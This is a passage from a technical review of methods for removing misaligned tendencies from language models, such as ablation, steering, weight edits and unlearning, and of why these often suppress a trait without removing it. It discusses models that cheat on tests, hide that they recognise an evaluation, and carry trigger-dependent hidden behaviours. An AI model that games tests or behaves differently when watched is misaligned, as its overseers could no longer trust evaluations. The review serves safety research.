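| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data evidently mattered a great deal. Bad medical advice and a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos gave similar directions when both were written as conversation. Rewriting the medical advice as code gave a noticeably different direction. Changing only a dataset's format also reduced the misalignment it produced by an average of 52.5%.

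The team then tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate. They did not test a random direction, so it is unclear how much ablating one would have raised the rate. Still, general damage to the model seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the figure counts only answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

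Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment spreads by similarity. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average of the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from that average, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that misalignment depends on similarity, and that similarity of task matters more than similarity of subject. A model trained to be a bad tutor was a bad tutor in many subjects, but its misalignment carried over less to other tasks. On this account, a model's misalignment fades gradually with distance from its training data, and a direction fitted to one region may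 not work in another.

### Causing misalignment and curing it

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for smaller parts that control the behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared each with a version trained on good advice. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that the bad advice had strengthened or weakened, then steered along those features.

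About a fifth of the candidate features could make a well-behaved model misaligned, while random features almost never had this effect. The strongest candidate, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering along it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

Sometimes the most effective intervention used a different feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on bad medical advice had weakened a feature for the model's description of itself as an assistant. Strengthening that feature again cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%. This counteracts the misalignment but doesn't remove whatever produces it.

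Steering down the features that caused misalignment sometimes reduced it. Steering down one Gemma 2 feature, associated with dreams of world domination, brought the misalignment rate close to 1% in all three domains. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across domains. Three features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of misalignment, which suggests that separate features can produce misalignment independently. A feature can be enough to cause misalignment even if a particular misaligned model does not rely on it, in which case turning it down has little effect.

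Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether misaligned models rely on the same attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

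The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads from the same layers left it at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Moving their outputs from one copy to another recovered 59% to 119% of their usual effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

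A small set of heads had a large effect, but between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained. The test used only nine prompts. All three copies came from one original model and were trained on advice in ordinary conversation, the conditions under which Li and colleagues found similar directions. The same heads might not be involved in a copy trained on insecure code.

### Directions that change meaning

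Comparing directions in this way makes sense only if a direction has a stable meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges two ideas behind that assumption: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$. Adding $v$ at each strength steered a language model towards a different task, such as writing in a negative tone. Increasing the strength therefore changed what the model did, instead of making it do more of the same thing.

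Hewitt's other experiment produced two vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards a third task unrelated to either.

A toy network shows how this is possible. Suppose one neuron makes the tone gloomy when the component along $v$ exceeds 1, and another switches the answer to French and cancels the gloom when the component exceeds 3. Steering at strength 2 then produces gloomy English, and at strength 4 cheerful French. Similarly, a neuron might respond only when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both present, and override the effect each has alone.

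One objection is that gradient descent can find strange vectors that a model would never produce, and we might learn little from them about the concepts the model uses. Differences in means or sparse-autoencoder features might capture those concepts better. Hewitt sees no reason to regard these alternatives as more natural than optimised vectors. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and optimised vectors often steer better while doing less damage to the model's answers. Hewitt invites critics to define naturalness precisely and show that their definition excludes the counterexamples.

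Wollschläger and colleagues ran one check that could contribute to such a definition. They found that adding text to a prompt could greatly reduce how strongly the activations expressed one of their optimised refusal directions, so ordinary input can affect activity along that direction. If no text could produce a given vector, the case that the model itself uses it would be weaker.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Jalal-Kamali's results on clarifying questions seem to be an example, since the rate of questions rose smoothly as the steering grew stronger. But the experiments show that engineers cannot assume linearity. A direction that reduces cheating at one strength might do something else at twice that strength, and two interventions that are each safe alone might not be safe together. Ablation has the same problem, because the size of the shift it causes varies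 between inputs.

### Self-repair

Even when an engineer ablates the right component, the behaviour may partly survive because later components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes it more likely to develop backups.

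Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads. They compared the change in the score of the correct next token with the change in what the head itself added to that score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, ablating it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

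Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before a model turns the final residual stream into token scores, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the repair they measured.

Refusal shows a similar pattern. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sparse-autoencoder features whose ablation would stop a model refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 110 features, but 77 of these could be completely inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, the share of 861 harmful prompts on which it worked fell from 70% to 43%. In Gemma-2-2B it fell from 33% to 12%. They concluded that ablating the active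 features had switched on some of the dormant ones, which then helped to restore the refusal. A list of only the features active in the normal model would have missed these backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of compensation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons with a number $\lambda$, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Between those limits, the contribution of a later unit to the verdict was close to a straight line:

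$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}$ is the part that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably. Of these, 52 had a negative $\gamma$, meaning they opposed the core, and the other 16 reinforced it.

Suppose a component for cheating contributes $5\lambda$ to the score for deleting a test, and a counterweight contributes $1 - 2\lambda$. In the normal model, $\lambda = 1$ and the score is $5 - 1 = 4$. Ablation sets $\lambda = 0$, and the score becomes $0 + 1 = 1$. The score has fallen by 3 instead of 5, and a quarter of the tendency remains. The counterweight follows the same rule as before, and its contribution rises from $-1$ to $1$ only because $\lambda$ has changed, though the network can appear to have reacted to the damage.

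On this account, an engineer might be able to anticipate the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found that the match between what the core writes to the residual stream and what a later unit reads from it predicted how strongly that unit responded, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The match can be calculated from the weights alone, but it does not predict whether the unit will oppose or reinforce the core. They tested only one kind of judgement, read from a single token, so their rule may not describe how a model plans a long task. It also may not describe Prakash and colleagues' dormant features, which could be true backups or could have been held at zero by the same signal that normally produces refusal.

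### What complete removal would require

When Jalal-Kamali ablated a direction at all 80 layers, no later layer could write the signal back along it, but the network could still produce the behaviour along another direction. To remove a disposition completely, an engineer would have to find every direction that can sustain it, including those that matter only after the others have been ablated. The engineer would therefore have to search again after each ablation, on a network that now behaves differently.

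Each further ablation also costs more. Suppose a useful concept has a cosine of 0.3 with each of $k$ cheating directions, all at right angles to one another. Ablating all of them leaves this share of the signal that later layers read for the useful concept:

$$1 - k \times 0.3^2 = 1 - 0.09k$$

The value is 0.91 after one ablation and 0.55 after five. Later directions usually remove less of the unwanted behaviour, as Wollschläger and colleagues saw with refusal, but ablating each one does similar harm.

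It is also unclear when to stop looking for more directions, because a failed search doesn't show that none remain. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that their later directions may have worked less well because the model had few left, or because each new direction had to satisfy more conditions and was harder to find.

The most promising target for removing a drive to score well is probably whatever its different forms share. An engineer could collect examples of cheating on code, breaking promises and falsifying reports, and compute one direction from the mixture, much as Joad and colleagues did with 11 kinds of refusal. Their direction stopped most refusals but left between about 13% and 30% of them, even though the mixture included every kind they had studied. The engineer would not have a complete list of the drive's forms, so ablation might work on every task in the mixture and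 fail on one that nobody thought to include.

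## Editing the weights and testing whether the trait is gone

An engineer can make an ablation permanent by writing it into the weights. But a model that behaves well after such an edit may still contain whatever produced the old behaviour.

### When a weight edit equals ablation

Each layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$, which turns the layer's internal activations into the vector it adds. If $r$ is a unit direction, an engineer can stop the layer from writing along it, as abliteration does for refusal, by replacing $W$ with

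$$W' = W - r\,(r^\top W)$$

For any input, $W'$ produces the same vector as $W$ but without its component along $r$. If the engineer changes every matrix that writes to the stream in this way, including the one that supplies each token's starting vector, the stream never gains a component along $r$. Ablating $r$ after every layer has exactly the same effect, because removing a component from a sum is the same as removing it from each term.

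The weight edit only approximately matches the run-time version if the engineer misses a matrix or a bias, which is a constant vector that some layers add to their output. The match also fails if the run-time version used a different direction at each layer. Models such as Gemma 2 multiply each entry of a layer's output by a learned number before adding it to the residual stream, and this can put back a little of the direction.

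Some run-time interventions have no simple equivalent in the weights. Russinovich's defence against prompt injection steers only at tokens that software has marked as coming from a tool, and a weight edit could do the same only if the activations contained that information. When a weight edit is exactly equivalent to an ablation, it has all the same faults.

### Rewriting a single fact

The best-known direct edits change facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring the activations of MLP layers around the middle of the network had a large effect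 at the last token of the subject's name.

The team then treated the output matrix of one such layer as a lookup table. When the model reads the subject's name, the layer's internal activations form a vector $k$, the key, and the matrix turns it into $Wk$, which carries what the model recalls. To change the fact, they searched for a vector $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer, then altered $W$ so that the key produced it. In simplified form, the edit is

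$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $v^*$, as intended. For another subject with key $q$, the output changes by $(v^* - Wk)$ times $(k \cdot q)/(k \cdot k)$. The change is zero if the two keys are at right angles. If $q$ is as long as $k$ and has a cosine of 0.3 with it, the other subject receives 30% of the change, so an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome might also disturb what the model recalls about the Louvre. The full formula reduces this spillover by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text. A change of this form, one column vector times one row vector, is called a rank-one change.

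These edits usually held when the question was reworded, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also say that the tower is in Italy.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the edits worked because Meng's team had found where the facts were stored. They measured how strongly restoring each layer brought back a fact, edited the fact at different layers, and found almost no relationship between that measure and the edit's success. Some layers were better places to edit than others, but knowing where the tracing pointed for a particular fact barely helped predict whether the edit would succeed.

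An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer that produced the old one, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 4 to the score for "Paris". An engineer could change layer 6, or could leave it alone and make layer 9 subtract 4 from "Paris" and add 4 to "Rome". Both edits give the new answer, but after the edit to layer 9, layer 6 still adds 4 to the score for "Paris". That may be enough for someone who only wants a corrected answer, but it suppresses the old fact rather than removing it.

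Later work suggests that an edit's location does affect how well it lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues found that edits confined to the parts of a model that look up a fact held up better under rewording and relearning than edits to parts chosen by tracing their effects on the output. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) works at a finer scale, breaking the vectors stored in MLP weights into features and deleting those that belong to a concept, such as Harry Potter or guns. It reports more complete and robust erasure than earlier methods, with less damage to other knowledge.

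A single fact can involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tried to delete 18 facts by switching off neurons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their research, says that 15 of the facts took between 44 and 273 neurons each. When they intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez, because its remaining knowledge still led it to a famous Latin American writer.

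### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A habit has no single key that an engineer can look up and rewrite, but the most widely discussed weight edit of 2026 targeted a habit. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of space. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make this model better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled. The researchers presented this as a new kind of programming, in which a language model reasons about what weights compute and rewrites them directly.

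Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran Qwen on all eight, averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted, which gave a loop direction $u$. This is an ordinary difference in means. Astra then changed what neurons in layers 15 and 19 wrote to the stream. If $w_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes, the edit replaced it with

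$$w_j' = w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the neuron no longer writes along $u$. At $\alpha = 6$, a neuron that used to write 1 unit along $u$ writes −5, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active. Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of training problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
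| All neurons, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Reversing the component reduced looping more than deleting it did, probably because other parts of the network also push towards looping and the reversed neurons counteract them. The final edit was therefore at least partly suppression. It also left some of the habit in place, since 33.1% of the edited model's answers still hit the token limit, compared with 93% before the edit.

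Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. Let $a$ be the layer's internal activations, and let $v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$ for each edited neuron and 0 for the rest. The edit then adds this to the layer's output:

$$\Delta = (v \cdot a)\,u$$

The direction $u$ is the same in every context, while the strength $v \cdot a$ depends on the context through $a$. In their view, Astra behaved like a clever researcher who combined a known technique with well-chosen synthetic data. They improved the result by training $v$ while keeping $u$ fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's own long outputs. Their argument covers only the Qwen edit and does not explain how Astra could tell from 17,253 raw weights that a small network had learned to play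 Breakout.

Astra had spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and strengths by trial and error. Barry found that this could also be done without reasoning about weights, by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, for a small edit that strongly affects looping tokens and barely affects productive ones. Each solution took about a minute. The resulting edit used Astra's direction, changed an eighth as many weights, and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests.

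A third fix for the loops acts in a different part of the network. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients, using correct answers the model had written itself. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, while changing 1,398 random weights gave 16.3%. The edit was concentrated on one nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Qwen has no biases, but a constant channel's output is also constant, so an edit confined to these channels works like a bias. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as such an edit.

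Syed's edit therefore reduces the habit with a constant push in the first layers, while Astra's reduces the same habit with a variable push much later in the network. In Syed's tests, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, adding Syed's edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score from 52.1% to 62.2%. As with single facts, an edit's success at some location is weak evidence that the behaviour comes from there.

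Astra's edit removed an obstacle to a mathematical ability that Qwen already had, rather than giving it a new one. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could not meaningfully improve performance. Putting steering into the weights makes it permanent but does not turn it into a different kind of intervention.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

An engineer can also look for a disposition in the weights themselves. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* starts with two small fine-tunes, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite. For the coding assistant, these might teach cheating and honest repair. If $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_h$ are the resulting changes to the weights $w$, the edited model has weights

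$$w' = w - \beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_h)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Subtracting $\Delta_h$ cancels what the fine-tunes have in common, such as practice at writing Python. The method reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it often generalised further than steering the activations.

That makes it one of the more promising edits for a drive, but the difference reflects how a model learns to cheat in a short fine-tune, which may not be how this model learned to cheat in its original training. Subtracting it could add a new tendency against cheating without removing the old tendency to cheat. The edited model might look the same whether the old tendency was removed or only counteracted. Further training can also bring misalignment back after a weight edit.

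### What unlearned models still know

Unlearning provides the clearest evidence of how often a trait remains after it seems to be gone, because answers to factual questions can be checked. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some of the models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing, so they seemed to have forgotten.

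But in the usual multiple-choice test, a model has to reply with a letter, and it can fail because unlearning has damaged its ability to do so. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The training had hidden the knowledge in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted much like a backdoor trigger, disrupting the model's internal computation whenever the model read it. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test had this effect. For two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions, rising to 72% to 84% when the researchers counteracted the disruption.

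Other models suppressed the right answer near the last layers, after it seemed to have formed partway through the network. This happened with four training algorithms, including gradient ascent, which simply makes the forbidden text less likely. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and several hundred times more active with an algorithm called TAR. In a few of the 23 models, the suppression of some answers depended on only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

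It is easier for a model to rank the right answer first than to produce it. A model that was never trained on cybersecurity might sometimes pick the right option because the others sound implausible, and only a comparison with such a model could show how often. The internal evidence is harder to dismiss, because answers that return once the disruption stops must have been recoverable from what remained in the model.

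In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion by testing models' answers. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then asked about others that could not be inferred from them. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, according to the abstract published by MATS, an AI safety research programme. The researchers also tested the models on invented birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that they first had to teach the models these birthdays by fine-tuning. They warn that tests on such recently taught facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

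Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (late November 2026) described a controlled study in which models that seemed to have forgotten something could appear to remember it once the questions and prompts changed. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. This is the highest rate they found, so typical rates may be much lower.

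### Misleading signs of recovery

A test can also wrongly indicate that the weights still contain knowledge that has been removed. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model. If the model learns a fact during the test, a right answer is little evidence that the weights already contained it. Deeb and Roger guard against this by testing the model on different facts from the ones they teach it.

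The scoring can also mislead. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that further training on unrelated material raised WMDP scores for five of six unlearning methods. For one of the five, general knowledge scores rose too, so the model may simply have become more capable. When the researchers read the recovered answers, only 40% to 47% looked genuine, and the rest contradicted themselves or were badly garbled.

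After unlearning, forgotten material sometimes appears in a reasoning model's written reasoning but not in its answers. This gap does not prove that the weights still hold the material. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested a model that had memorised fictional writers and then gone through unlearning. In one run, replacing the reasoning with a short unrelated text lowered the rate of recalled answers by as much as the apparent gap. The weights were the same both times, so the text before an answer could account for a gap of that size.

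These objections lower some recovery rates, but low test scores are still not good evidence of removal. Training on outputs rewards any change that produces the right outputs, and blocking a capability often takes a smaller change than reorganising the network to remove it. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that a network stores a capability in whatever form was useful for prediction, spread across weights that do other things too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise says that models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to cut out a single capability after training.

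One remedy is to train a new network instead of editing the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains one from random weights to imitate the unlearned model. The new network can learn only what the unlearned model's outputs reveal, so most of the blocked knowledge isn't passed on. It relearned harmful abilities about as slowly as a network trained from scratch without them. This is good evidence of removal, but the method requires training another network.

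### From facts to drives

An edit that stops a coding assistant from cheating may leave the drive intact and only block its effect on the output, as happened with knowledge in most of the 23 models. Deeb and Roger's warning probably applies to drives too. Researchers usually give a model organism its flaw by fine-tuning, so a method that removes that flaw may work less well on a drive that developed over a long reinforcement learning run.

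The comparison may make drives look harder to remove than they are. Hazardous knowledge consists of thousands of separate facts, while a drive might be much smaller, especially if its habits share one representation of the grader. But Jeung, Yoon and colleagues point out in *DUSK* that a model retrained without certain data would still know whatever that data shares with the rest. An assistant that had never learned to cheat would still know what tests are for and how people cheat on them. A successful edit has to leave that knowledge in place, which makes it hard to tell a remnant of the drive from ordinary knowledge.

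Experimenters also can't test for a drive by checking against a single correct answer, as they can for a fact like the Space Needle's location. Deleting a test, for example, is cheating in one project and good maintenance in another. They have to judge each case and then compare how often the model cheats before and after the edit.

Tests of a drive can also fail because a model with a drive to score well has a reason to behave differently when it recognises a test. The model may give no outward sign that it has recognised one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This problem matters less for tests of facts. The blocks that Shone and Dunlap found were side effects of training, and no model was pretending to be ignorant.

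Testing only a model's outputs can miss a disposition even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours. One was trained to bring up Israeli food only in 2027, and the behaviour never appeared because no prompt in the audit mentioned that year. Auditors that could see only outputs identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of attempts. Steering along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most raised this to 61%, and adding a readout of the neurons raised it to 75%. With the neuron readout, the auditor identified the Israeli food behaviour in all three attempts. But these tools compare a fine-tuned model with its original, and if a drive formed during the main training run, there may be no original without it.

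### Checks that separate removal from suppression

Any of the following checks can expose suppression, though passing them all does not prove removal.

- Compare probabilities as well as outputs. Show the treated assistant an honest and a cheating solution to the same bug, and measure how likely it finds each. If it still prefers the cheating one but no longer writes it, something is blocking the output. A model that never cheated should take the same test, because any competent model gives some probability to bad code.
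- Look at the middle layers. If the activations there predict cheating as well as they did before the edit, and the signal disappears only near the end, the edit has probably blocked the answer on its way out. As in Craftax, the probe has to do better than one that sees only the task.
- Change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the assistant's behaviour still follows the grader's supposed preferences, the drive is still there. If it doesn't, the engineer should check that the assistant can still report those preferences. Otherwise the edit may have removed the information and left the motive.
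- Vary the wording, language, format and kind of task, with and without steering against test awareness.
- Repeat the search for directions, features and neurons on the edited model, in case the edit has activated backups.
- Measure how quickly the drive comes back, including on tasks that the new training does not cover. An engineer could reward cheating on Python repairs, then see whether the assistant starts inventing figures in data analyses sooner than a similar model that never learned to cheat. When the drive grew during the main training run, the closest available comparison may be an early snapshot from that run, which differs from the treated model in many other ways.

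## Preventing or confining a drive during training

During training, an engineer can try to stop a drive from forming, or try to confine it to one part of the network that can be deleted later.

### One subspace, blocked at different times

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf tested how much the timing of an intervention matters. In one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf blocked the same small set of directions either during or after the fine-tuning on bad advice that produces emergent misalignment.

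Nadaf found these directions before giving the model any bad data. The model first wrote an answer under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran the model on that answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same, any difference in the activations could only come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and kept the strongest directions for each. The sets from different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.001.

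Several directions together span a subspace. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are unit vectors at right angles that span it, projecting the subspace out means ablating all of them at once:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

Nadaf did this at three of the model's 48 layers, every time the model processed text during fine-tuning. With the projection, the fine-tuned model gave no broadly misaligned answers to any of 83 questions, compared with a rate of 27.7% without it. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, so removing arbitrary directions does not explain the result. The control is imperfect, because a random subspace probably carries less of the model's activity, and removing it may disturb the model less.

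Projecting out the subspace did much less after the bad fine-tuning. When Nadaf did this to an already misaligned model while it generated text, misalignment fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace again made almost no difference. The subspace was therefore needed for the disposition to form, but most of the misalignment persisted without it afterwards. The finished model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour, or ablation may be less effective after training.

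Restricting the weights during training did not work either. Nadaf stopped two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. One possible reason is that what a layer adds along a direction $r$ depends on its internal activations $a$ as well as on its output matrix $W$:

$$r \cdot (Wa) = (r^\top W)\,a$$

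The restriction fixes $r^\top W$, but training can still change $a$ by altering earlier layers.

Nadaf also tried three weight edits on misaligned models after training, and none removed their misaligned disposition. One was meant to remove a standing tendency towards misalignment while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency. Another subtracted the persona part of the fine-tune's weight changes. This part made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it had no more effect than removing a random part of the same size.

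The third edit gave the clearest result. Nadaf edited the weights so that certain matrices no longer wrote along the subspace, then added the persona signal back at increasing strengths to see when misalignment returned. If the edited model had lost the disposition, it should have needed a stronger signal than the unedited one, but it did not. When Nadaf searched the edited model for the persona directions again, about 97% of what turned up lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

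A different weight edit might still work. All three failed edits used the same rough translation from activations to weights, and it barely overlapped with the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. Nobody has tried editing those directions after training. Nadaf restricted them during training, which somewhat lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers. But it also made the model much worse at portraying a capable bad character on request, which a novelist might reasonably want.

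### What the successful projection cost

The model that gave no misaligned answers had also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was fine-tuned on. It showed that behavior at a rate of 0.902 before the projection and 0.000 with it. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss in advance, and concludes that the intervention "is not behavioral surgery".

The collapse is hard to interpret. The narrow lesson was itself bad advice, and the same alignment score measured both the lesson and the broader misalignment, so anything that improved the answers overall would lower both. Reckless medical advice may be just one form of the disposition, in which case losing it is desirable. Or the model may have lost the capacity to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf did not run the tests that would distinguish these explanations, or test the projected model's general abilities.

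This leaves open the most important case for the coding assistant, whose training data would reward a useful skill and a bad habit together. The developers would want to keep the skill, so a projection that blocked both would be no better than skipping the training.

All of Nadaf's results come from one model with 14 billion weights and one method of fine-tuning, but other work offers some support. Nadaf reports that Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt projected out a persona direction while fine-tuning models of two other sizes with a different training method, and that misalignment fell at both sizes. Helena Casademunt and colleagues reported in 2025 that a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, cut misalignment by about a factor of ten. They found their directions by comparing the original model with a misaligned fine-tune, so a developer has to train a misaligned model before using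 the method to prevent misalignment.

### Why training finds another route

Nadaf reviews three other attempts to act on a trait during training, all of which failed. Runjin Chen and colleagues penalised activity along a trait's direction, but the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu penalised a set of features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment came back during the second pass through the data. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while fine-tuning it, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, whereas steering equally strongly along a random direction lowered it. Their results come from a single training run per condition.

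Steering can backfire because the weights learn to compensate for it. Suppose training pushes a trait component towards 5, and the model starts at 2. The table shows what happens if the component always reaches 5 during training and the engineer then switches the steering off.

| Steering during fine-tuning | What the weights learn to add | Component once steering stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
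| −3, away from the trait | 6 | 8 |
| +3, towards the trait | 0 | 2 |

Drake and Eberstadt give much the same explanation for their result. The last row is the idea behind preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues also proposed. The steering supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, which developers add during training and leave out when people use the model.

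Steering adds a constant to the activations, which does not change how the training error responds to the weights, so training can still push the activations along the trait's direction. Projection removes the activations' component along that direction before they reach the next layer, so changing that component during training cannot reduce the error. Training can still use every other direction.

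A small example shows what that leaves open. Suppose the model's tendency to cheat depends on its activations through

$$s = 0.8\,(h \cdot d) + 0.6\,(h \cdot e)$$

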